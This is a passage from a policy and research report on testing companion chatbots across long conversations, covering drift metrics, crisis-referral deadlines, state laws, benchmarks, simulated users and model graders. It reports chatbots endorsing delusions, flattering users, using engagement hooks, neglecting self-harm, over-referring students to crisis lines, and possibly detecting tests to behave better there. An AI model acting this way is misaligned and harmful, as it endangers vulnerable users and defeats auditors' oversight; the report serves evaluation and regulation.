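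Recovery needs its own rule because a general rule requiring consistency would work against it. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion has to change its position, which is why Mehta and colleagues call a model's consistency with itself a double-edged sword.

### A conversation in which every reply passes

Suppose a user spends 20 turns on a theory that a neighbor is watching them. The validation score is 0.30 for the first reply and rises by 0.02 each turn, reaching 0.68 at turn 20. A rule that caps each reply at 0.70 finds nothing wrong. The average over the whole conversation is 0.49, which also looks harmless. The first five replies and the last five give a different picture:

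$$\bar{s}_{\text{first}} = \frac{0.30 + 0.32 + 0.34 + 0.36 + 0.38}{5} = 0.34, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{last}} = \frac{0.60 + 0.62 + 0.64 + 0.66 + 0.68}{5} = 0.64$$

The rise is 0.30, twice a limit of 0.15. If an auditor recalculates each rule after every reply, the breaches appear at different points.

| Rule, with illustrative limits | First breach |
|---|---|
| No reply above 0.70 | None by turn 20 |
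| Latest five replies at most 0.15 above the first five | Turn 13 |
| At most 5 of any 10 consecutive replies above 0.50 | Turn 17 |
| Running total of at most 4.5, with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Turn 19 |

A test that stopped at turn 12 would find no breach of these rules, so a rule about change over time must also specify how long the test conversation lasts.

Unlike a plain sum, the running total depends on the order of the scores. If the same scores came in reverse, it would peak at 3.99 and end at 3.73, compared with 4.88 for the rising conversation, because the strongest endorsements would count for less by the end.

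Counting rules have a practical advantage when scores are imprecise. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a formal language for rules about how often a signal exceeds a threshold within a period, and a way to calculate how far the signal is from changing the verdict. In the last ten replies of the example, the sixth-highest score is 0.58. If every score fell by 0.08, only five would be above 0.50. If a grader's scores are often wrong by 0.10, the breach is too narrow to rely on.

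No research supports 0.15, 4.5 or any other limit used here. The formulas make a rule testable, but a regulator would still have to justify the numbers, for example by basing them on decided cases, as brokerage regulators did.

### Passing without improving

A provider could comply with the rise limit by measuring each session separately. If the user has the same conversation about the neighbor over two evenings, ten turns each, the outcome for the user is the same, but the scores rise by only 0.10 each evening, which is within the limit. The running total, if it restarts at zero, reaches only 3.95 on the second evening.

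The remedy is to attach the measurements to the user and the persona, and to continue them across sessions and model updates. The provider could delete the messages and keep only the average of the first five scores, the last few scores and the running total. The total should fade with the number of turns rather than hours, because otherwise it would shrink overnight while the chatbot's stored memory of the user stayed the same.

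A rise limit also favors a chatbot that flatters from the start. One that scores 0.68 on every reply has a rise of zero, although it validates the user far more over 20 turns than the chatbot in the example. A provider whose chatbot failed the test could also pass by making the early replies more flattering. If the first five replies each scored 0.50, the rise would be only 0.14. The chatbot that always scores 0.68 would exceed a limit on the running total at turn 11, so the two rules work better together. A regulator could also set the starting point using scores from reference conversations.

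The hardest problem is that a chatbot should sometimes change its behavior during a conversation. If the user mentions at turn 10 that their mother has died, the chatbot should become gentler, but a limit on rising warmth would count that as drift. A rule that treated appropriate changes as drift would also penalize ChatGPT-5 for referring the simulated user in the study by Kirgis and colleagues to outside help more often as the delusion deepened.

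Scoring unjustified validation instead of warmth avoids some of this, because comforting a bereaved person doesn't endorse anything false. But unjustified validation is harder to score. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, warns that a proof applies to the formula, not to the sentence a person wrote, so a wrong translation produces a "confidently wrong certificate". For example, a provider could prove that its chatbot's warmth never rises, even though the legislature was concerned about the chatbot encouraging false beliefs.

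### The same message with and without its history

An auditor can separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the user's latest message by holding that message constant. In a matched-history test, the chatbot answers the same final message twice, once with the preceding conversation and once without it. If the model and its settings are the same, the difference in scores is due to the history:

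$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[s(r \mid h, u)] - \mathbb{E}[s(r \mid u)]$$

Here $u$ is the final message, $h$ is the conversation before it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repeated attempts, because a model can give different replies to the same input. The final message must make sense without the history. "My neighbor parks facing my window, so he must be watching me" would work, but "I was right about him, wasn't I?" would not, because the model would only ask who "he" is. If replies to the first message scored 0.35 on average without the history and 0.65 with it, the history would have added 0.30.

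The auditor also has to use a fixed history. Simulated users who respond to the chatbot take each conversation in a different direction. In *Lost in Delusion*, two runs with the same invented user had diverged somewhat by turn 13. Moore and colleagues avoided this by drawing every test from the original transcript. The tested model answered each of the user's messages, but they never added its answers to the history used for later tests.

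Their test compared longer histories with shorter ones that could already include up to 20 messages. Besides the rise in replies that failed to discourage self-harm, they found that each additional 100 messages raised the rate of relationship behaviors, such as expressing romantic interest, by about 6 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Both figures control for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Only messages late in a conversation have hundreds of others before them, so an auditor should test the same messages at every history length. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the history with the difference between early and late messages.

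Stored memory can go through the same test. *Recalling Too Well* compares the answers to each question given with no context, with the full chat history, and with the notes that three memory systems extracted from it. It counts how often an answer that was correct without context switched to the biased option. Some answers would change on a second attempt anyway, so an auditor should also repeat the question without context and subtract those changes.

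A test that finds a difference still needs a control to show which part of the history caused it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who made 90 queries on average, and with invented conversations unconnected to any of the students. Llama 4 Scout's excessive agreement rose by 25% with the real conversations and by 15% with the invented ones, so more than half of the increase seems to come from having a long history of any sort. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either real conversations or memory profiles, so a provider can't claim that the effect is unavoidable.

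An auditor could add a version that keeps the user's messages and replaces the chatbot's earlier replies with more careful ones. If the score drops, the original replies were part of the cause, and the provider is most clearly responsible for that part.

The direction of the change also matters. *Please Reach Out* (2026) placed short contexts before a user's description of psychiatric symptoms and compared how often models recommended professional help. Contexts designed to discourage referrals reduced them in nearly all the models, although the models still took the severity of the symptoms into account. A rule could treat a fall in referrals for the same symptoms as a failure, while allowing a rise after a history of distress. This would address only part of the problem of appropriate warmth, because a chatbot that knows about the mother's death should answer "I can't face work today" differently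 from one that doesn't.

The test has other limits. A chatbot that flatters equally with and without a history shows no difference, so the test cannot replace a limit on the level of validation. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that a transcript written by another model may put the tested model in a situation it would never have reached. A replay can also understate the problem. When they replayed the transcripts to GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which came from the same model. Part of the gap arose because they had chosen passages that were harmful, but the original products may also have used instructions and memories that the replay left out.

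### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

Suppose a law requires a chatbot to eventually refer anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis line. An inspector finds a mention followed by 300 turns without a referral. The provider can answer that the referral might have come at turn 301, which sounds absurd but is a correct reading of the rule.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, explain that a finite record can prove that something eventually happened, but can't prove that it never will. One forbidden reply therefore proves that a ban was broken, but no number of good replies proves that the next will be good. They use a logic with three verdicts. A property is true if every possible continuation of the record would satisfy it, false if every continuation would violate it, and undetermined otherwise. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*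 (2018) uses the term "bad prefix" for a record that violates the property however it continues, which is what an inspector needs to prove a breach.

If the law says that every mention of suicide must eventually lead to a referral, no record can prove that a chatbot obeyed or broke it, because a missing referral may still arrive and a new mention may still go unanswered. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) point out in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* that a monitor for such a property may never reach a verdict.

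A deadline makes the referral rule testable. If the referral must come within three turns of the mention, a mention at turn 10 with no referral by turn 13 is a breach, whatever happens later. If the user leaves at turn 11 without a referral, the case is undetermined, and the provider should report it separately rather than count it as a success. For a mention of suicide, the law could require the referral in the same reply, which leaves no undetermined cases. A court might also treat the conversation as finished when the account is closed and decide the case then, but by that time a referral is no use to the user.

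Even a well-stated rule can be tested only against what was recorded. *SoK* points out that a monitor can be correct about everything in the record and still miss a failure that the record omits. If an app saves typed messages but not voice calls, the monitor will miss any breach that occurs in a call.

### Repeated crisis expressions

Few legal provisions depend on the order of events in a conversation, but rules for users who mention suicide more than once do. The most precise of these rules was in California's AB 1988. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *AB 1988* (2026), the bill would have applied to any statement that reasonably indicated an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged in context and not by keywords alone. After one such statement, the chatbot would warn the user and give contact details for a crisis line.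 After another within 72 hours, it would stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote.

The bill passed the Assembly but not the Senate. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), updated on July 3, records that the final Senate committee hearing was canceled on June 26 at the author's request, and lists no later action. The legislative session has since ended, so the bill has almost certainly lapsed.

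The 72-hour rule is still a good model of a testable trigger. If two crisis expressions come no more than 72 hours apart, the pause must start immediately. An inspector with a test account could check this in minutes. But a user who writes about suicide every fourth evening would get a new warning each time and never a pause, because the expressions are 96 hours apart. Adding a longer count, such as three expressions in 30 days, would close this gap.

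The bill was much less precise about how the pause ends. An earlier version set a pause of 20 minutes, which an inspector could time. The amended version brought in a human moderator, which is probably better for the user, but set no deadline for the review. An operator without weekend staff could leave someone in crisis with only an automated message from Friday night until Monday and still comply. The bill's author argued that "every minute matters", and the rule could have reflected this by setting a limit in minutes on the moderator's response.

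Oregon has enacted a looser duty, which takes effect in 2027. *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) requires an operator's protocol to establish how the companion "provides additional intervention" for a user who continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. The operator must base this on clinical best practices and expertise, but the law sets no number of expressions, turns or hours. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado and Georgia also require protocols to include escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

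Oregon's wording has one advantage over California's, because it clearly covers someone who mentions suicide every fourth evening and so "continues" to do so. Its weakness is that it sets no deadline. If the chatbot repeats the same hotline number at turns 5, 9 and 30, an inspector can't tell from the statute alone at which turn the additional intervention became overdue.

The operator's own protocol may provide a testable standard. Oregon requires operators to publish the details of their protocols, so if an operator commits to a different intervention in the next reply, an inspector can test for that. An operator could avoid this test by publishing a vague protocol. Legislators could prevent that by requiring each protocol to state what counts as a repeated expression, what the chatbot will then do, and how soon, while leaving the clinical choices to clinicians.

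### One conversation or all users

The formulas so far test one conversation at a time. Other rules cover a whole population of users, for example by allowing at most 1% of conversations to breach the rise limit. A parent with a child's transcript could prove a breach of a rule about one conversation but not of the 1% rule, because that child's conversation might be among the permitted cases. The European Commission's test of whether a chatbot is "likely to create emotional dependencies" also concerns many children. A rule about every conversation suits conduct where one failure is unacceptable, such as ignoring a mention of suicide. A permitted failure rate is more realistic for gradual validation, where graders will sometimes be wrong.

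The rule also needs to define how the failure rate is calculated. Suppose a provider has 99 conversations of ten replies each, with no failures, and one conversation of 1,000 replies, half of them failures. The failure rate is 25% if the auditor counts failed replies, 1% if the auditor counts conversations with any failure, and 0.5% if the auditor averages the rates of the individual conversations. Moore and colleagues pool the replies, which gives long conversations more weight. That is reasonable in a test of selected transcripts, but if a legislature wrote only "failure rate", the provider could choose the calculation that gives 0.5%.

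Conversation length causes a further problem, because a longer conversation has more chances to fail. Medical researchers deal with this through survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to nine language models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight messages pressing them to change the answer. The hazard $h(t)$ is the chance of a first failure at turn $t$ if there has been none before, and the survival function $S(t)$ is the chance of getting past turn $t$ without one:

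$$S(t) = \Pr(T > t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(i)\bigr)$$

If a chatbot has a constant 0.5% chance of failing on each turn, about 90% of conversations last 20 turns without a failure, but only 37% last 200. A provider that tested 20 turns could truthfully report a 90% success rate for a chatbot that fails in most 200-turn conversations.

Li and colleagues classify a conversation with no failure by turn 8 as right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before any failure occurred and the conversation might still have failed later. An auditor should treat a test that ends at turn 20 without a failure the same way.

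They also found that sudden changes of direction between a user's messages sharply raised the risk of failure, while a larger total amount of change was associated with a lower risk. They suggest that models adapt. Another possible reason is that only conversations that have not yet failed can keep accumulating change. The lower risk is therefore weak evidence that gradual escalation is safe, especially since the questions were academic ones with known answers.

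Two chatbots can have the same failure rate but fail at different points in a conversation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a measure called restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of steps until a failure, counting the full length of the test if there is none. If one chatbot fails in 10% of 20-turn tests, always at turn 2, its average is 18.2 turns. If another fails equally often but always at turn 19, its average is 19.9. The second chatbot scores better, but its later failures could be more worrying in a companion, because the risk may still be growing when the test ends.

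A rule could therefore require a minimum survival probability at a conversation length that heavy users reach, such as $S(200) \ge 0.95$. If the hazard is constant, the chatbot could fail in no more than about one reply in 3,900.

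## How can long conversations be tested before a product is released?

If a rule requires at least 95% of conversations to get through 200 turns without a failure, an auditor can work out how many test conversations are enough. A chatbot that failed in exactly 5% of conversations would have only a small chance of getting through 59 of them without a failure:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

If 59 test conversations all succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that the chatbot meets the standard. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 conversations. Even 59 conversations contain 11,800 replies, and someone has to write the user's half of each conversation. The auditor's confidence applies only to conversations like those in the test, so the result depends heavily on who or what plays the user.

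### Who plays the user?

A fixed script sends the same messages in the same order, whatever the chatbot replies. It is the cheapest method, and it lets an auditor compare two chatbots on identical messages. *SPINE* (2026) reviews several earlier sycophancy tests that used prepared chains of objections or five-turn dialogues built around set persuasion strategies. But if a companion chatbot suggests that a scripted teenager call a cousin, the teenager's next message won't respond to the suggestion.

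An auditor can also replay real transcripts, as Moore and colleagues did for *DelusionEval*. Every model then answers the same history of real user messages, but the auditor doesn't see how the conversation would have developed in response to the chatbot's own replies. This is a serious limitation if a chatbot's earlier replies help sustain a delusion, as Mehta and colleagues found.

A simulated user can adapt to the chatbot's replies. In *SPINE*, each new challenge is based on the chatbot's last reply, for up to 25 turns. The auditor can give the simulated user the same character and instructions every time, but each conversation will still go differently.

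People are the only testers who can become attached to a chatbot, but testing with them is slow and expensive. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 20 sessions of five to ten minutes for each of 2,028 people would add up to 3,380 to 6,760 hours of conversation. No auditor could repeat that after every model update, or ethically recruit lonely teenagers to test whether they become dependent.

| Method | What stays constant | Main cost | What it misses |
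|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The user's messages | Writing the script | The user's reaction to each reply |
| Replay of real transcripts | The whole conversation before each reply | Collecting and anonymizing transcripts | The effect of the chatbot's own earlier replies |
| Simulated user | The character and its instructions | Computing, and checking the simulation against people | Real attachment, and any human habit the simulation gets wrong |
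| Human testers | The product and the schedule | Weeks of people's time | Harm that takes longer than the trial, and often the most vulnerable users |

### What EUDAIMONIA tests

*EUDAIMONIA*, which its researchers released in May 2026 and extended in September, replays messages based on real chats. Its criteria come from a design code that the researchers wrote after sessions with more than 30 psychologists and discussions with safety staff at AI companies. Attorneys in lawsuits over chatbot harms also contributed. The test covers nine requirements under three principles:

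- The chatbot should be open about being a machine. It should not imitate human speech habits such as "um", speak of "we humans", or stay silent about being an AI when a user treats it as a person.
- It should protect human relationships. It should not invent a personal life, claim emotions, defer to mistaken users, flatter them unprompted or present itself as a replacement for other people.
- It should not use engagement hooks, which are tactics that prolong a conversation or draw the user back beyond what the user asked for.

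The code also deals with notifications and time limits, but the test leaves these out because a single reply can't show them.

These criteria are much stricter than Colorado's draft list of behaviors. The grading instructions list "I missed you", "I'm always here for you" and "Come back anytime" as examples of violations, so all three of the companion's messages to the teenager would probably fail. But the instructions allow such messages if the user explicitly asked for a companion, which a teenager who chose one in an app has arguably done. The design code reserves this choice for informed adults, but the grading instructions do not mention age, so a regulator who applied them to minors would have to remove the exception.

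The main test has 969 opening messages. Of these, 322 are real messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the other 647 are rewrites by language models. Each of the 3,147 checks pairs a message with a requirement that at least one model broke when answering it. The violation rates are therefore high by design and do not measure how often a chatbot misbehaves in everyday use.

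Across 26 models from six companies, failure rates ranged from 13.8% for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3, which xAI had released 19 months earlier. On average, models failed 63% of the checks on disclosing that they were an AI and 63% of those on replacing human relationships. Letting a model reason for longer made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 30.8% of the checks without extended reasoning and 30.9% with the largest reasoning allowance.

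To test later turns, the researchers ran 16 models on the 229 conversations whose first violation came after the opening reply. These conversations contain 541 user messages and 728 checks. A model fails a check if any of its replies in the conversation breaks that check's requirement.

| Model | Opening checks failed | Multi-turn checks failed | Opening messages with any violation | Conversations with any violation |
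|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% | 32.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% | 40.7% | 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% | 53.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% | 61.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% | 64.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% | 68.2% | 76.0% |

Most models look worse in the longer conversations, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of length because each one gives a model several chances to fail. The mix of requirements also differs, with engagement hooks accounting for 26% of the multi-turn checks and 16% of the opening ones.

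The models ranked similarly overall on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.73, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to fourteenth. An auditor who tested only opening replies would have judged it one of the better models.

The researchers also continued 90 of the opening messages with a simulated user for three more exchanges. Models broke a requirement in a later reply 45.9% of the time when their first reply had met it, and 82.4% of the time when their first reply had broken it. A failure in the first reply is therefore a useful warning, but testing only first replies would miss many later failures.

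### Replaying conversations that went wrong

*DelusionEval* uses much more extreme material. Moore and colleagues divided the chat logs of people who had experienced delusions into excerpts of up to 20 messages. They looked for excerpts that made sense without earlier context and in which the original chatbot often behaved badly, and eight researchers reviewed the candidates. The resulting 589 conversation histories come from 18 people and test for 16 behaviors. A model grader scores each new reply from 0 to 10 for the behavior being tested, and each behavior has its own cutoff.

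| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |

An auditor needs separate scores for different behaviors. For example, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, seldom endorsed delusions or flirted, but it also hardly ever discouraged self-harm. Broad categories can also mislead. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% for "delusional" replies combines four behaviors, the most frequent of which was bringing up metaphysical themes, at 41.1%.

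Replaying existing transcripts is cheap, at between $34 and $228 per model for one full run, including the grader. Protecting the people in the transcripts is harder. Moore and colleagues kept most histories to 20 messages because they could not reliably anonymize longer ones, and they do not release the longer histories behind their finding about 350 extra messages. A regulator could hold such transcripts on a secure system and run the tests there.

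### Suggestible users and persistent ones

Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech published in August 2025, tests chatbots with a simulated user. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes 30 conversations of 20 turns in which the language model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who may chase conspiracy theories or wild ideas. The Decoder reported that when the benchmark launched, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points for safety and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

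Later tests have adapted the design. Kirgis and colleagues also had Kimi-K2 play the user, and two people graded all 1,120 turns. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) modified the 20-turn setup so that models also stated what they assumed about the user. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents a broader benchmark, with an "AI Nutrition Label" for the public. It also examines how much the results depend on the choice of measures and their weights. The weights matter because an overall score could rank Qwen3.5-9B high or low depending on the weight given to discouraging self-harm.

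A chatbot's test results can depend on which character the simulated user plays. Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with the characters in *AI induced psychosis* (2025), which concluded that the model was susceptible to one type of user and not the others. An auditor who tested it with only one character could have misjudged how it responds to other users.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) has the clearest design for testing the effect of length. Salmani and Lewis tested three open models with a simulated user who kept pursuing one of two harmful requests. For short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every step and followed every branch, which produced 2,048 paths per run. The number of paths doubles with each message, so for long conversations they followed a sample of 2,500 paths for each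 model and request. One automated classifier labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

The models gave safe first replies 85% to 100% of the time. By the sixth reply, the rate was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%. The rate fell even while the simulated user's messages were becoming less openly harmful, so more extreme requests don't fully explain the decline. But the user was hostile throughout, unlike the teenager, and the researchers did not check the classifier against human judgments. The study is good evidence that a test of a few replies can miss later failures, but it doesn't predict how fast a companion would deteriorate with an ordinary user.

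### Do simulated users behave like people?

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated users at the same point in the same conversations, just after the chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who answered pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

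The simulated user responded mostly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief, the simulated user objected 16.2% of the time if the belief appeared correct and 58.1% if it appeared wrong, even though it was supposed to hold the belief itself. In one conversation, a real user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user explained why it fails.

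A simulator that corrects its own mistakes is a poor stand-in for someone with a growing delusion. It may drop the theory about the neighbor as soon as the chatbot supports it, and the chatbot would then pass a test that a real user would have made harder. Two larger Claude models reacted to challenges more like real users, but they pushed back far too often, after up to 50% of challenges. Showing the GPT simulator examples of real replies did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. It helped to tell the simulator to use only knowledge the user had shown, but it still disputed challenges that it judged wrong.

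Other comparisons have found simulated users too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too similar a style and rarely showed realistic frustration, which made the chatbots look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found simulated users more polite and more inclined to ask questions than real users.

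*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for simulated users, based on 909 conversations about math tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a profile of a user's background and writing style produced ratings of chatbots that had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings, which is high enough to be useful for comparing tutors. Loneliness and delusion are very different from those tasks, so an auditor would need a separate comparison with people before relying on simulated users on those topics.

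A regulator could require that comparison for each simulator. The developer would take real conversations from consenting users, have the simulator write the next message at many points, and report how often the simulator and the real users each disagreed with the chatbot, changed the subject or left. In Huang's data, real users changed the subject 6% to 10% of the time, and the simulators never did.

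### Can an auditor rely on a model grader?

Raw agreement between a grader and human raters can be misleading, because two raters who nearly always answer "no violation" will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* compared three graders with human annotators on 180 replies.

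| Requirement | Two humans | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 86.7% (κ 0.73) | 82.2% (0.65) | 79.4% (0.59) | 71.7% (0.44) |
| Claimed emotions | 85.0% (0.68) | 92.5% (0.84) | 77.5% (0.56) | 77.5% (0.53) |
| Flattery | 90.0% (0.76) | 70.0% (0.44) | 65.0% (0.33) | 65.0% (0.38) |
| Engagement hooks | 95.0% (0.90) | 82.5% (0.66) | 77.5% (0.55) | 57.5% (0.18) |

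People agreed well on flattery and engagement hooks, which are central to dependence, but the graders did noticeably worse. Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on claimed emotions, whereas the detectors in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did worst on that behavior. That paper's grader matched one human annotator's labels 92.4% of the time overall. An agreement figure therefore applies only to the definition and replies used to measure it, and a provider shouldn't be able to cite one from a different test.

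The annotators for *EUDAIMONIA* were members of the research group, not clinicians. Clinicians may judge a reply kind when the design code treats it as an engagement hook, or dangerous when the code permits it. Human raters can also disagree with each other. In the study by Mehta and colleagues, agreement on whether a chatbot's message endorsed a delusion was only 0.60 (kappa). For such judgments, a regulator should have several clinicians label the same conversations independently, and compare the grader with their labels only where the clinicians largely agree.

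The choice of grader can decide whether a product passes. The same replies from Claude Opus 5.5 had a violation rate of 28.5% when graded by Claude Opus 4.6, 29.3% by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.2% by GPT-5.4. Under a 30% limit, the model would pass with the first two graders and fail with the third. The graders ranked the models almost identically, so a regulator can compare products more safely than it can apply a fixed limit.

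Graders may also favor replies in the style of their own developer's models. Compared with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.6 points more lenient toward Anthropic's models than toward others. Part of that gap reflects how the two graders treat any model with few violations, but about 4 points remain. The simplest precaution is to forbid providers from using their own models to grade their products.

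Even rare grading errors add up over a long conversation. If a grader wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 1,000, about 18% of flawless 200-turn conversations will contain a false violation, which is well above the 5% failure rate the rule allows. People therefore have to check every flagged reply before it counts as a violation. They also have to read a random sample of the unflagged replies, because a grader that missed most violations would otherwise make the product look safe.

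A regulator should specify the grader as exactly as a measuring instrument, including the model's version, the full grading instructions, the cutoffs, the settings and the number of attempts. Repeated attempts matter because results can vary. Akpinar and colleagues made three attempts at each label, and all three agreed only 86.8% of the time. *FIGS* uses one set of instructions for a sycophancy score and another for specific rules. Separate instructions would suit enforcement because a provider can contest a named violation more easily than a score.

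Commercial models are risky to use in tests because their owners can change or withdraw them. Gemini 2.0 Flash became unavailable while the *EUDAIMONIA* researchers were extending their test, and they had to substitute another model. An open model avoids this problem because the regulator can store its own copy. When a better grader becomes available, the regulator should have both graders score the same stored replies and adjust any limits before retiring the old one.

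### From fifty replies to several months

Short tests may be better at ranking chatbots than at measuring how they behave later in a conversation. In the study by Salmani and Lewis, the three models came in the same order at the sixth reply as at the fifty-first, for each of the two requests. But the best model's safe-response rate on the first request fell from 46% to 28%. A regulator could therefore have used the sixth reply to compare the models' safety, but not to check whether they would meet a minimum standard later. Three models are too few to generalize from, and Claude Opus 4.6's fall in the *EUDAIMONIA* ranking shows that the order can change.

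Months of use also differ from one very long session because the software closes conversations, stores memories, drops old text and may switch to a new model. *DelusionEval* has no memory system, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that memory could materially change the results. A better test would divide the turns into many sessions and leave the product's memory on. If the product compiles memories in the background, the auditor has to wait for that process between sessions or have the provider trigger it.

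A test could reasonably match the average length of the donated chat histories that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed, which was 439 messages over about 28 sessions. If a turn is a user message and its reply, 28 sessions of eight turns, or 224 turns in all, would be roughly that long. The heaviest users have much longer histories. People in the logs of delusional conversations averaged about 20,000 messages, and 224 turns would cover little more than 2% of such a history.

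Simulated users cannot show whether a person becomes dependent. *EUDAIMONIA* states that its test measures precursors of harm and that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time. A regulator could examine the link between precursors and harm by scoring several products with the test and then following consenting users of each for six months. If the products with fewer violations did not produce less attachment or isolation, the regulator would have to change the criteria.

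### What if the provider knows the test?

A provider that trains its model on the official test may improve the score without improving the product. The opening messages of *EUDAIMONIA* became public in May 2026, before the release of the four models added in September, but the researchers kept the multi-turn conversations and their labels secret. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra had the lowest violation rates on both sets, which is good evidence that their improvement was not limited to the public messages.

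The withheld conversations come from WildChat, so their text is already public, and only the selection and labels are secret. Testing a commercial model through its owner's servers also sends the test messages to that company. A regulator should therefore replace part of its secret set after each round and publish the retired part. Training on the published part isn't a problem if the improvement carries over to new conversations. A much higher score on the public set than on the secret set would suggest that it hasn't.

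Rewording a test can also reveal whether a provider trained its model on the official wording. In one experiment with *EUDAIMONIA*, small changes in wording that preserved the meaning reversed 71 of 324 verdicts, introducing a violation in 35 cases and removing one in 36. This near-even split is consistent with ordinary variation. If the model had been trained on the official wording, the new versions would mostly introduce violations.

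A model might also recognize that it is in a test and behave better only there. The software that anonymized *DelusionEval* inserted full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat. Simulated users who are always polite and never change the subject may be just as easy to spot. Seven people who tried to tell *EUDAIMONIA*'s rewritten messages from real ones were right only 29% of the time. Guessing would have produced 50%, so they probably noticed a difference but misread it, and a model might notice it too. The researchers instead conclude that the rewritten and real messages are indistinguishable.

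Auditors can make test accounts less obvious by varying spelling, message length and time of day. The law should also forbid providers from treating suspected test accounts differently.

### A minimum protocol

An auditor could repeat the following steps after each model update:

1. Record the versions of the app and the model, the provider's instructions and the memory settings. Run the tests through the product that customers use.
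2. Replay a secret set of real conversations with short and long histories, keeping the final message the same, and repeat each test several times.
3. Run at least 59 conversations of 28 sessions with each of four simulated users: a lonely teenager, someone with a growing delusion, someone who repeatedly mentions suicide, and a contented student who wants help with homework. Use simulators from at least two developers.
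4. Score every reply with the specified grader, and have people check all flagged replies and a random sample of the rest.
5. Report each behavior and each simulated user separately, next to the results for the previous version.
6. Keep the conversations, scores and grading instructions so that another auditor can repeat the work.

The contented student tests for overcorrection, such as a chatbot that responds to an algebra question by referring the student to a crisis line. Testing the actual product matters because most automated tests use the API, a direct connection for developers' software. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same conversation starters through the API and ChatGPT's website and found large differences. Results for the same model through the API also differed when they tested it again two months later. An auditor should therefore run the protocol more than once on an unchanged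 version to learn how much the scores normally vary.

The provider should have to explain any behavior that gets worse by more than that variation, even if the overall score improves. Claude Opus 5.5 broke slightly fewer of *EUDAIMONIA*'s opening checks than Claude Opus 4.7, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher.

Computing costs shouldn't prevent regular testing. With messages as short as those in the donated companion chats, the model processes about two million tokens in a 224-turn conversation, because it rereads the history for every reply. At the price Moore and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4, 59 conversations would cost roughly $300. The simulated user and the grader also have to read the history, which might triple the figure, and longer messages would raise it further. Paying people to check the flagged replies would probably cost more.

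Human testers can't follow this schedule, but a provider could run a month-long randomized comparison with consenting adults before the first release and again after any major change to the chatbot's personality or memory. If people grew more attached to a version that had done better with the simulated users, the auditor would have to correct the simulated users before using them to approve another update.

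## How can real conversations be checked without reading everyone's messages?

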